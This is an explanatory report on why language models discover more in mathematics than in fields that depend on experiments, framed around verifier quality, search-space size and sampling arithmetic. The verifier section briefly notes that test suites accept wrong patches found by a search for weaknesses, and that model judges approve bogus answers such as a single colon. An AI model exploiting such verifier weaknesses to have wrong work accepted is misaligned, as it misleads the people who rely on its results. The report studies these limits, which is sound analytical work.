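# Why language models discover more in some fields than in others: feedback quality and the size of the search space

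## The puzzle of models that know much and discovered little

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, which have also been given further training. The text covers so much of what people have written down that one model can answer questions on both organic chemistry and Roman law, a range no single person has. Yet until about 2025, these models had added almost nothing to that knowledge. Since then they have produced important new results, many in mathematics and far fewer in fields where research depends on experiments or judgement. The quality of the feedback on a proposed answer and the number of possible wrong answers may explain much of this difference between fields.

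In August 2023, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, why models that had memorized almost all recorded knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel argued that a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom, and that this might point to a cure. Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries and thought this was mainly because the models lacked skill. In his view they knew enough, particularly in biology, where knowing many facts matters more than it does in physics, but they could not yet put the facts together well. He expected larger models to change that, but admitted he had no real answer for why such a large advantage in knowledge had not already led to discoveries.

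The question reached a wider public in February 2025 through *Dwarkesh's Question*, a short post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The blogger had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made discoveries, but nobody had asked them. By 2025 he was less sure, and he relayed Patel's report that nobody had given a good answer.

In the same month, the theoretical computer scientist Cole Wyeth (2025) went further in *My model of what is going on with LLMs*, claiming that language models had never done anything important. Wyeth wrote that they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science", though the claim excluded narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Wyeth argued that this record would make no sense if intelligence were a single quantity that rises until it passes the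 human level, so some mental function must be missing, and finding it would probably take decades. Wyeth suspected that training was the cause, because a model that learns only to predict the next word has little reason to learn to deliberate. Asked what would refute this view, Wyeth answered that a true and reasonably novel paper in mathematics or theoretical physics, with a model as the main contributor, would change it completely.

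The strong version of the argument has not held up. Wyeth conceded as much in late 2025, and in November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Kai Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Patel's question has been only partly answered. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel judged that models in mathematics now make the connections between distant ideas that had been missing, though the gains are more in proofs and counterexamples than in new theories. Progress in other fields is uneven. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found a sharp rise in the discovery of software vulnerabilities but no clear rise in improvements to algorithms. None of these results is a medical cure of the kind Patel first had in mind.

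### What counts as a discovery

In the rest of this report, a discovery is a claim, proof, design or program that is correct, useful and not previously known to anyone.

Recalling a fact, however obscure, is not a discovery, and neither is solving a problem whose answer somebody already has. A model that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad has worked out proofs that were new to it, but the organisers already had solutions. Most tests of AI models use problems with known answers because they are easier to grade. Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* describes an exception, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which consists of research questions that no one has solved.

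It is harder to say whether recombining known facts counts as discovery. RAND's commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) points out that anyone can chain a few well-known facts together and get a correct new result, and that the hard part is getting one that matters. Patel's imagined cure also combines two facts from the medical literature, but it would count as a discovery because people could use it, not merely because it was new and correct. The test is therefore the value of the result, however it was reached. This seems fair to the models, since much human discovery also consists of combining existing ideas.

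Usefulness is a matter of degree, and RAND's commentary warns that researchers judge it partly by taste and fashion. The computer scientist Donald Knuth describes a modest but clear case in a passage quoted by Simon Willison (2026). He had spent several weeks on an open problem when he learned that Claude Opus 4.6, then three weeks old, had solved it. New concepts rank much higher. The mathematician Daniel Litt, in the post excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), expects to lose a bet, made at three-to-one odds, that AI systems would not write good mathematics papers on their own. But he also asks whether a model could invent schemes or perfectoid spaces, abstract objects around which mathematicians have built whole areas of research.

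Novelty is also hard to establish, because it requires showing that nobody already knew the result. Abram Demski, a researcher who asked readers for counterexamples to Wyeth's claim, passed on a second-hand story about a chemist who was stuck on one step of a synthesis. A language model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change to the set-up, which worked. The advice seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed it came from a web page, but a search using the details of the advice found nothing. As Demski said, this is weak evidence of novelty. By contrast, Patel recalls that when models began to solve open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, similar solutions sometimes turned out to be in the literature already.

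### How a model learns

Training starts with a program that cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model uses the tokens before it to give a probability to every token that could come next. The program then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the token that really came next would have received a little more probability. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model. This procedure rewards giving high probability to what people wrote, not truth or novelty as such.

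Another program generates an answer from the model by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. The same question can therefore get a different answer each time, so it can help to ask more than once. The model's coverage of a problem is the probability that a sampled answer is good. Researchers estimate it with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right.

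The second stage of training, reinforcement learning, works by reward. The model writes whole answers, a verifier scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The verifier may be a person, another model, a laboratory experiment, a suite of software tests or a program that checks proofs. When an automatic check determines which of the model's own attempts to reinforce, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifier can accept a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or reject a right one, which is a false negative.

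Lean, a language in which people and models write proofs for a computer to check, is one of the strictest verifiers. Kit Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean tests whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results in the system, which is a far harder test than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing. People still have to make sure that the theorem in the Lean file is the one they wanted.

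A model can also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This can help because the model does only a fixed amount of computation for each token, which may be too little for a hard step but might be enough for a series of easier steps, each written down for later ones to use. Wyeth at first thought this limit nearly ruled out deliberation. After a reader pointed out that a model also has access to the internal results it computed at earlier tokens, Wyeth corrected the post but still held that training does little to encourage long deliberation about a question.

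A scaffold is a program that calls a model repeatedly, runs tools such as Lean, stores results and chooses what to try next. Without a scaffold, a base model produces a single stretch of text and stops.

### Sharing knowledge and creating it

In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) divides language models into two types by the source of their reward. Knowledge-sharing models learn to produce answers that paid raters or customers approve of. They can reach the limits of human expertise but will rarely pass them. Knowledge-creating models are trained on results in the world, or at least on a check that does not depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program runs faster, so their reward is not tied to what people already know. Cunningham treats the two types as ends of a continuum and dates the shift towards the second to the eighteen months or so before February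 2026.

A small economic model makes the difference between sharing and creating knowledge precise. Suppose L people each have one hour of labour and know some recipes for making a good. The fastest recipe anyone knows takes c hours per unit. Its owner hires everybody else, so total output is L/c. With 100 people and a two-hour recipe, output is 50 units. If a knowledge-sharing language model gives everyone the recipe, output stays at 50, but the owner's profit disappears and the gains spread evenly. If a knowledge-creating language model finds a one-hour recipe, output doubles to 100. The assumption that the best recipe was already in use everywhere is unrealistic and understates the value of sharing. But it isolates the effect of a discovery, which is to reduce the labour needed per unit below the lowest anyone had reached.

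Extra computing also helps knowledge-creating models more than knowledge-sharing ones. One query to a knowledge-sharing model returns roughly what an expert would think, and a hundred more queries add little. Cunningham argues that with a knowledge-creating model, it can be worth using billions of tokens on a single problem if the solution applies widely.

Cunningham's answer to Patel's question differs from Amodei's. Amodei's explanation is that the early models lacked skill. Cunningham's is that they were trained to win human approval and got about as far as that training could take them. Dates alone aren't enough to tell which is right, because models became more skilful over the same period in which training against automatic checks spread. Comparing fields can help, because a general rise in skill should improve most kinds of research together, while better feedback should mainly improve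 the kinds where good feedback is available.

Human judgement does not strictly limit what models can discover, either. Cunningham notes some exceptions, and in the chemist's story, if true, a model produced a useful idea that no one seems to have written down. Training on approval allows this but does not particularly encourage it.

### Discovery as a loop

Discovery can be thought of as a loop with four steps: propose, check, keep and learn. The model proposes an answer from the search space, which is the set of all possible proposals for the problem. A verifier checks the answer. The scaffold keeps the answers that pass or come closest to passing. The outcome is then used to improve the next proposals.

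FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system mentioned in reply to Demski, applied this loop to a problem about cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with no three in a line. A language model wrote millions of short programs, each meant to construct a large set, and a computer ran them and measured the sets. The model then wrote new programs based on the better ones, as in biological evolution, and a few eventually built a set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The stock of programs improved, but the model itself did not change. In reinforcement learning, the last step changes the model's internal numbers instead. The loop can also run without any outside check, in which case it is closed and the tasks, answers and judgements all come from the model.

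Mathematicians work in a similar way. One reply to Demski described thinking up five half-baked generalisations, rejecting four, finding that the fifth also fails, and noticing a useful trick in the failed attempts. The mathematician Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that work with AI involves "a lot of throwing things at the wall to see what sticks".

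How much throwing it takes is a matter of simple probability. Let p be the chance that one try succeeds. The try fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. So the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose a model finds the right idea once in 10,000 tries on average. A person who asks once, or even ten times, will conclude that the model cannot do it. The chance of finding the idea at least once is about 10% in 1,000 tries, 63% in 10,000, and 95% in 30,000. If the model finds the idea only once in a million tries, the chance in 10,000 tries is about 1%, and if it can never find the idea, more tries won't help.

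The formula takes p as given, but in practice p varies from problem to problem and nobody knows it beforehand. If half the problems in a set have a p of one in 5,000 and the other half have a p of zero, the average is one in 10,000. Ten thousand tries at each problem will then solve about 43% of the set, compared with 63% if every problem had the average p. Nor can p be calculated from published successes alone. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten problems, for under $2,000 each, on which the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, remarked that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. A discovery cost at most $2,000 if there were no such failures, but up to $200,000 if there were 990.

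All this covers only the chance that at least one of the answers is right. A right answer is useless unless someone or something can recognise it. If each try has a one in 10,000 chance of being right, 10,000 tries yield, on average, one right answer and 9,999 wrong ones, and picking one at random gives the same chance of being right as a single try. The model can sort the answers itself only to the extent that it judges answers better than it produces them, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap.

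Another case in the discussion of Demski's question was Google's AI co-scientist, which produced five hypotheses about a biological problem, one of which matched a result that the scientists had verified but not yet published. Some readers were impressed, but one objected that one of several guesses is likely to sound like the answer to someone who already knows it. The scientists could recognise the matching hypothesis by comparing it with their own result. On an open question, they would have had to run an experiment for each of the five.

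## What a model trained on human text can propose

Finding the cure that Patel imagined requires combining two facts from different medical papers. A language model may have been trained on both papers without ever combining the facts. Training only makes the text of each paper more probable, and no step retrieves two stored facts and works out what follows from them. The model can do that only later, while writing an answer, and only if the question and the text so far lead it to recall both facts.

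### Facts that are stored but hard to reach

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this with artificial text so that they knew exactly what the training data contained. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and trained a small model on several differently worded biographies of each person. They then trained it on questions about some of these people and tested it on questions about the rest, for whom the training data had included only biographies.

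The model recalled birth dates with close to 100% accuracy and majors with 98%, but it did much worse when it had to do something with a fact. After practice on 10,000 people, it could tell whether a person's birth month was an even number only 76% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. It did even worse at comparisons. Allen-Zhu and Li ranked 100 majors arbitrarily and asked which of two people had studied the higher-ranked one. The model was right 54% of the time after practice on 50,000 people, and larger runs with 2.5 million examples were barely better than guessing. Its accuracy rose above 99% if it first wrote down both majors.

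The model could almost never identify a person from their attributes. Even given all the details of a person's life, it could not produce a first name unless its training biographies put some of those details before the name. Allen-Zhu and Li blame left-to-right training, in which a model that learns to predict a birth date from a name is not trained to predict the name from the date. They found the same weakness in GPT-4, a leading commercial model of the time. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 could produce the next sentence 66% of the time and the preceding one less than 1% of the time.

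This matters for discovery because researchers often have to search backwards. To treat a symptom, for example, they must find everything that might cause it, including causes that the literature links to the symptom only in writing about the cause.

Current models do far better than the ones in those experiments. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the problem remains. Their test, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the article up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether it could supply what comes next. To test whether it knew the fact, they asked four ordinary questions, two in the same direction as the article and two in reverse. They asked each of 13 models every question eight times.

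The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Yet they could not recall 26–34% of them directly, and they could not recall 11–12% even when allowed to reason first. Rare facts were the main difficulty. GPT-5 had stored 91% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 98% of those from the most-visited, but it could recall only 53% of the stored rare facts, compared with 78% of the popular ones. The findings of a specialised research paper are probably more like the rare facts.

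The definitions make the gap between storing and recalling facts look somewhat larger than it is. A model counts as storing a fact if it succeeds at either of two tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it answers all four questions correctly, so one wrong answer is a failure of recall. The contrast between rare and popular facts does not depend on this, since both groups had to meet the same standard.

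Calderon and colleagues also found that models can recognise answers that they cannot produce. GPT-5 recalled 74% of facts when the questions ran in reverse, compared with 83% when they were direct. When it could choose from a list, it did slightly better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones. So GPT-5 had encoded the facts but had difficulty recalling them in reverse without a list of options.

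### The frontier of possible truths

Better recall would give a model more material to combine, but a discovery also has to go beyond anything in the training text. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of how often a model will do this successfully. They start from a 2024 proof by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala that a certain kind of language model must hallucinate, or state falsehoods fluently.

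Kalai and Vempala used an old statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 sightings, and 50 species appear in the notebook exactly once. The chance that the next bird will be a new species is then about 50 in 1,000, or 5%. For text, let μ be the number of facts that occur exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents. Then μ estimates how much of the truth, weighted by how often people would write it down, is missing from the data.

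A well-calibrated model's probabilities match how often things really occur, so roughly a share μ of its output will be statements that are not in its training data. Kalai and Vempala assumed that each document makes one statement, that the training data contain only true statements, that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that every statement outside the training data is equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, almost everything new the model writes is false, so discovery is practically impossible.

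Uzunoglu and colleagues keep the first three assumptions and relax the last. They argue that science has structure, which makes some unseen statements much more plausible than others. They therefore divide the unseen statements into a small frontier and a vast remainder. Given the training data, each statement on the frontier is true with a probability between two fixed values, α and β. In the remainder, Kalai and Vempala's assumption still holds, and almost every statement is false.

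Now let γ be the average probability of truth of the frontier statements that the model actually produces. A share γ of them will be discoveries and a share 1 − γ will be hallucinations, so the model makes

γ / (1 − γ)

discoveries for every hallucination. If γ is one half, the exchange rate is one to one. A cautious model that keeps to near-certainties with a γ of 0.9 makes nine discoveries for every falsehood, but they will be small ones. With bold conjectures and a γ of 0.01, it makes 99 false statements for each true one. The formula is simple arithmetic, and the substance is in the assumption that no frontier statement is certain. It means that a model cannot have the discoveries without the hallucinations.

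The theory also limits how much of a model's output can consist of discoveries. Let ρ be the share of its unseen statements that miss the frontier and land in the hopeless remainder. If the model is well calibrated and the data set is large, the expected share of discoveries lies between

α(1 − ρ)μ and βμ.

Suppose 20% of the training documents state a fact that appears nowhere else, α is 0.1, β is 0.5, and half the new statements miss the frontier. Then between 1% and 10% of what the model writes will be discoveries. Calibration errors widen this range at both ends. The proof also requires that, when calibration is measured over groups of statements, no group mixes frontier statements with ones from the training data. As Uzunoglu and colleagues admit, α and β are hard to estimate for any real science, so the bounds cannot yet give a forecast.

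Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether more once-only facts lead to more discoveries. In their materials experiment, a model is given a set of chemical elements, the desired properties and a description of a crystal structure with the composition removed, and must name the exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a public database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in a September 2025 copy. They kept the number of training examples the same and varied only the share that involved a combination of elements that occurred once. As that share rose from zero to 100%, the open model gpt-oss-20b went from finding 21.3% of the test materials within 16 attempts to finding 27.8%.

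In the genomics experiment, models had to find a single change to a 200-letter DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation in three cell types. Success again rose with the share of rare examples, here sequences that overlapped little with any other in the training set. The trend also appeared in materials when the number of different element combinations stayed fixed, so it did not come from variety alone. It vanished when the models trained on the same data three or five times, which made them less well calibrated, as the theory predicts. When Uzunoglu and colleagues tested a model on unseen materials from the same copy of the database as its training data, hallucinations rose along with discoveries.

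The experiments support the direction of the effect better than the details of the theory. The theorem counts single statements, whereas the materials experiment counts combinations of elements, each of which can have many formulas. That may be why models whose training data had no combinations that appeared only once still found over a fifth of the materials. These were also rediscoveries, since the materials were already in a database by the time of the test, though the models could not have read the answers.

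If the theory is roughly right, training a model to say only what its sources support will reduce its discoveries as well as its errors. That fits Cunningham's distinction, since training a model to satisfy expert raters gives it an incentive to avoid the frontier. But this trade-off applies only to what a model proposes, so a verifier that removes the false statements can make it worthwhile to accept even a great many errors for each discovery.

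### A loop that samples pairs of facts

In *LLM Daydreaming*, the writer Gwern took up Patel's question and suggested that models lack two things. The first is the ability to learn from experience. A model's internal numbers are usually frozen after training, so nothing it works out in one conversation changes how it approaches the next. Gwern compares this to the kind of amnesia that prevents people from forming new memories, and knows of nobody with that condition who has made a major discovery. The second is background thinking. A model computes only when someone gives it a prompt, while people keep thinking when they are resting or doing something else, and sometimes have an idea unrelated to the task at hand.

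Gwern's remedy is a program that runs in the background. It picks two random items from a store of facts and asks a model to look for a deep, non-obvious connection between them. It then asks a model, acting as critic, to score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Ideas that pass go back into the store. Gwern argues that sampling pairs is enough because an idea made from two facts can later be paired with a third. Almost all pairs yield nothing useful, so the process is expensive. Gwern guesses, by analogy with the brain, that it might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use, and calls this the "daydreaming tax". The number of possible pairs also grows much faster than the number of facts.

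Frozen weights do not completely prevent discovery, since FunSearch succeeded with a frozen model and a growing store of programs. Gwern's loop has a similar store but uses a critic instead of FunSearch's exact check. Gwern justifies the critic by arguing that judging is easier than producing, just as laughing at a pun is easier than making one.

When valuable ideas are rare, even an accurate critic can accept mostly worthless ones. Suppose that one pair in 10,000 gives a valuable idea, and that the critic accepts 90% of the valuable ideas and rejects 99% of the worthless ones. From a million pairs, it will accept 90 of the 100 valuable ideas and about 10,000 worthless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred accepted ideas is valuable. For half of them to be valuable, the critic could accept only about one worthless idea in 11,000. The loop makes this worse because it stores the accepted ideas,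 and false ones then become ingredients of later ideas. Gwern sees this danger and wonders whether outside judges should review ideas before the program saves them.

The critic needs different abilities for each of its three scores. To judge novelty, it must recognise when an idea already exists. The WikiProfile results are encouraging here, because models were good at recognising facts they could not recall. The critic can judge coherence partly from the text of the argument. But a useful idea must be true, and recognising familiar material is not enough to judge that. The model has probably read the answers to WikiProfile's multiple-choice questions, whereas no one has yet written down whether a new hypothesis is right.

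In the frontier theory, a frontier statement has, by definition, at most a probability β of being true, given the training data. A critic with access only to the same text can pick out the most promising candidates, but on average at most a share β of them will be true. Exceeding that share requires new information, such as the result of an experiment.

The theory assumes that a model knows everything that follows from its training data, but no real model does. A mathematical conjecture may seem as likely to be false as true, even though it follows from axioms in every textbook. In that case, more computation can settle it, and a program such as Lean can confirm the result. But if the published evidence doesn't show whether a drug works, thinking longer about the same evidence won't settle the question. Gwern's loop should therefore do better in mathematics than in medicine, even with the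 same model in both roles.

### Whether a model can form a new explanation

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the problem begins when a model proposes ideas, before a critic has anything to judge. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses a division of reasoning that goes back to the philosopher Charles Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case: rain wets the street, it has rained, so the street is wet. Induction infers the rule from many cases, as when someone notices that the street is wet after every shower. Abduction starts from a surprising result and looks for an explanation. Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction of the kind that produces new basic principles.

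The main evidence is Einstein's general theory of relativity. When Einstein began to work on gravity in 1907, Newton's theory agreed with almost every observation. Experiments had shown that the mass that resists a push and the mass that gravity pulls on were equal to within about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Zahavy argues that Einstein could not have deduced the new principles either, because they were the premises from which everything else followed. Einstein imagined being inside a closed box accelerating through empty space, realised that this would feel exactly like standing in a gravitational field, and concluded that the two were the same phenomenon. In Zahavy's view, this step depended on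 a remembered bodily sensation, so a model that has only read about falling cannot take it.

Zahavy thinks a current model, given Einstein's physical assumptions, could plausibly derive general relativity. It might also catch the mistake about weak gravitational fields that delayed Einstein by two years, and it might even notice that Newton's physics conflicts with the theory of electromagnetism. To supply the missing step, Zahavy proposes world models, which are simulated environments where a system can act and see what happens. The proposal is for the physical sciences, and Zahavy accepts that mathematics would need something else in place of physical sensation.

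Several replies dispute the need for a body. *Abduction Without a Body* (2026) points out that a single counterexample refutes a universal "cannot", though it does not claim that current models have general scientific creativity. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, cite Max Planck. Classical physics implied that a hot object should radiate infinite energy. In 1900 Planck arrived at a formula that avoided this by assuming that matter exchanges energy only in fixed units, and no imagined sensation suggested the idea. They also cite Richard Feynman's later, largely deductive route to general relativity. But they too think that models lack something, namely a penalty for being wrong that is high enough to make them give up a rule.

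Experiments have begun to test parts of the argument. In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) gave 14 models small puzzles in which added rules ruled out the natural answer. In the simplest, a model has to fill in a hidden set that lies between two known sets of one element each. The natural answer is another set of one element. Under the added rules, the hidden set has at most three elements, one of them must stay fixed, and some operation must move others and undo itself when repeated. Only a set of three works, with one element fixed and two that swap places. In one family of puzzles, the three best models nearly always gave the natural answer without the added rules, and gave the correct unnatural one in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across all the runs, models gave the forbidden answer once in 13,300.

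So models can abandon a default when told that it is wrong, but the puzzles supplied the rules and the form of the answer, and Einstein had to find both. Shi and colleagues say that this larger ability remains untested. A more direct test would train a model only on old text and see whether it reaches general relativity. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several such models, with training text ending in 1900, 1913 or 1930. Even the 1913 cutoff is late for this test, since Einstein had the central idea in 1907 and published a draft of the theory in 1913. The model with the 1900 cutoff has about three billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so its failure would be weak evidence about what a larger model could do.

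The recent record in mathematics does not settle the matter either. Patel observes that models have produced proofs and counterexamples more than new theories. Zahavy would expect this, but it would also be expected if feedback were the main limit, because a proof, unlike a new theory, can be checked at once. General relativity was hard to check as well as hard to think of, since astronomers measured starlight bending near the Sun only years after the theory. It is therefore unclear from this example which of the two difficulties holds models back.

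### How an imitator can surpass its teachers

A model trained on human text can outperform the people who wrote it, even through simple imitation, though Zahavy's argument might suggest otherwise. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next move in records of chess games between players rated no higher than 1000. The resulting model played at a rating of about 1500.

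The gain came from choosing the model's most probable move almost every time. Suppose each player finds the best move in some position only 30% of the time, but their mistakes are scattered over many other moves. The model learns to give the best move a probability of 30% and each mistake much less. Drawing moves at random from these probabilities copies an average player, but always taking the most probable move finds the best one, as a vote among the players would. The method fails if the players tend to make the same mistake. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 also showed no such gain, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety in the data.

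Voting removes errors but adds no ideas. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for other ways a model can surpass its teachers, using an invented world of facts and simulated experts who each knew part of it. When 100 experts each got only 20% of the facts right and made independent mistakes, a model trained on their writing got more than 80% right. Voting does not correct a misconception that most people share, but a model could still learn the correct answer if the experts wrote more often about subjects they knew. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

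Their last experiment comes closest to Patel's cure. It tested whether a model could work out where a person's employer is based when one expert had written who the employer was, another had written where it was based, and no expert knew both facts. After training on 80,000 examples of two-step facts that fell within a single expert's knowledge, a model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. The score rose steadily with the number of examples, and it passed 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate step.

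A model trained to imitate can therefore propose things that none of its sources knew, as long as the parts are somewhere in the text. Patel's cure is an example, where the hard part is finding the right two facts among millions and then testing the result. A model could not have reached the equivalence of gravity and acceleration this way, because the idea was not in the physics of 1900. Abreu and colleagues call that kind of advance "skill discovery" and leave it outside their framework.

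## How the quality of feedback limits discovery

A model that looks for cures by combining facts from different papers will produce far more useless combinations than useful ones, so discovery depends heavily on the verifier that sorts them. Verifiers differ in five important properties. Accuracy is how rarely a verifier accepts wrong proposals or rejects right ones. Cost is the price of each check, and delay is the wait for the result. Detail is how much the result reveals about what to change. Resistance to gaming is how hard it is to get a wrong proposal accepted by exploiting the verifier's weaknesses.

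The table gives a rough comparison of five common verifiers, though quality varies a lot within each kind.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Cost | Delay | Detail | How hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Almost no false positives, if the formal statement is the intended one | Low, once the proof is in formal language | Seconds to minutes | The step that fails | Very hard, except through a badly stated theorem |
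| Test suite | False positives wherever tests are missing | Low | Seconds to minutes | The tests that fail | Fairly easy if there are few tests |
| Laboratory experiment | Errors in both directions, fewer with repetition | High | Days to years | A measurement, often without its cause | Hard, unless the measurement is a poor stand-in for the goal |
| Expert | Good on familiar work, less certain on new ideas | High | Hours to months | Written reasons | Moderately hard |
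| Model acting as judge | Often many false positives | Low | Seconds | Written reasons, which may be wrong | Often easy |

The cost and delay of each check limit how many proposals a search can try. If one proposal in 10,000 is right, finding a right one takes 10,000 checks on average. A single computer can do that in less than three hours if each check takes one second, but a laboratory that runs one experiment at a time needs about 192 years if each experiment takes a week.

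The amount of detail in the feedback affects how good the next proposals are. If a check reports only that a proposal failed, the model can't tell whether it came close. FunSearch's check measured the size of each set, so FunSearch could build on the better proposals even when they failed.

The accuracy of automatic checks varies more than the word "verifiable" suggests. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of the checks used in training. Programs that compare a mathematical answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting right answers. At least 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they rejected 7–14% of the right ones. Test suites mostly err by accepting wrong code. For 28.5% of a sample of real software tasks, a program that searched for weaknesses found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests. On one set of mathematics problems,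 a model acting as judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers, and in other experiments, model judges approved an answer that consisted of a single colon.

Even with formal proofs, the question can be mistranslated into Lean. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues, including formal statements that were vacuous and others that could not be proved. People can check the translation of one important theorem far more carefully than the thousands of translations in a benchmark.

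### Why rare discoveries need so few false positives

In the earlier example of Gwern's critic, 100 of a million proposals were right, and the critic accepted 90% of the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones. A person would have to check about 112 accepted proposals for each discovery. A verifier that accepted the same 90 right proposals but only one in a million of the wrong ones would accept about one wrong proposal, so about 99% of what it accepted would be right.

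For the general case, let p be the share of proposals that are right. Let t be the true positive rate, the share of right proposals that the verifier accepts, and f the false positive rate, the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Out of N proposals, Np are right and the verifier accepts Npt of them. The other N(1 − p) are wrong and it accepts N(1 − p)f of those. The share of accepted proposals that are right is therefore

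Npt / (Npt + N(1 − p)f) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Ten times as many proposals will yield, on average, ten times as many true discoveries and ten times as many false ones, so the proportion of discoveries that are false does not depend on the number of proposals, N.

It is often easier to think about the number of right proposals accepted for each wrong one, which is

p / (1 − p) × t / f.

The first factor depends on the model that makes the proposals and the second on the verifier. In the example, the model produces one right proposal for every 9,999 wrong ones. The weaker verifier has a t/f of 90, so it accepts about one right proposal for every 111 wrong ones. The stricter one has a t/f of 900,000, so it accepts 90 right proposals for every wrong one. As a rule of thumb, the false positive rate must be lower than the share of proposals that are right, or most of what the verifier accepts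 will be wrong.

This explains how a verifier can do well on ordinary problems and fail on open ones. If half of the proposals are right, 99% of those accepted by the verifier with 1% false positives are right. With the same error rates, that share falls below 1% when only one proposal in 10,000 is right. Models usually get questions with known answers right fairly often, so a verifier's accuracy on those questions is a poor guide to its value in a search for something rare.

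False negatives do much less damage than false positives. If the stricter verifier accepted only 45% of correct proposals, it would still accept 45 correct ones for each incorrect one. The search would need about twice as many proposals to make the same number of discoveries, which is practical when proposals take little time and compute to generate and check.

Another remedy is to check the accepted proposals again. Suppose the second check also has a 1% false positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first check's. It leaves 81 right proposals and about 100 wrong ones, and a third such check leaves 73 right ones and about one wrong one. In principle, three mediocre checks can filter proposals as well as one very strict check. But real checks tend to fail on the same proposals. Gupta and Joshi report an estimate that nine leading models acting as judges were worth only about two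 independent votes. Adding an experiment to a calculation should help more than having another model read the same argument, because an experiment and a calculation are less likely to share a mistake.

### The limits of trying again

Many systems sample answers until one passes a verifier, then submit it. In 2024 some researchers hoped this would let weak models match strong ones, given enough computing power. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* on short Python programming problems from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to check which accepted programs were correct.

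The accepted programs of weaker models were wrong more often. For some of these models, accepted programs were right less often than single attempts by GPT-4o, then a leading model. Such a model cannot catch up by resampling, even with unlimited attempts. Stroebl and colleagues noted that this limit does not apply to a proof checker, which they treated as free of false positives.

They also asked how many tries a model should make when a wrong program does harm. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of tries was at most five for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free. A model solves the easy problems within a few tries, and on the hard ones that remain, the first program to pass is more likely to be wrong.

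In October 2026, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gave an exact formula for the limit. Assume that the tries are independent and that the system picks at random among the accepted answers. Write a = pt for the chance that a try is both right and accepted, and s = pt + (1 − p)f for the chance that it is accepted at all. After N tries, the chance of submitting a right answer is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

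The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, which doesn't change with more tries. The second is the chance that at least one answer passes, which approaches one as the number of tries, N, grows. If one proposal in 10,000 is right and the false positive rate is 1%, the chance of success is 0.6% after 100 tries, reaches 0.9% after 1,000 and stays there. If the false positive rate is instead one in a million, the chance is 9% after 1,000 tries, 59% after 10,000 and 98% after 50,000. More computing is therefore worthwhile only if the verifier is strict enough.

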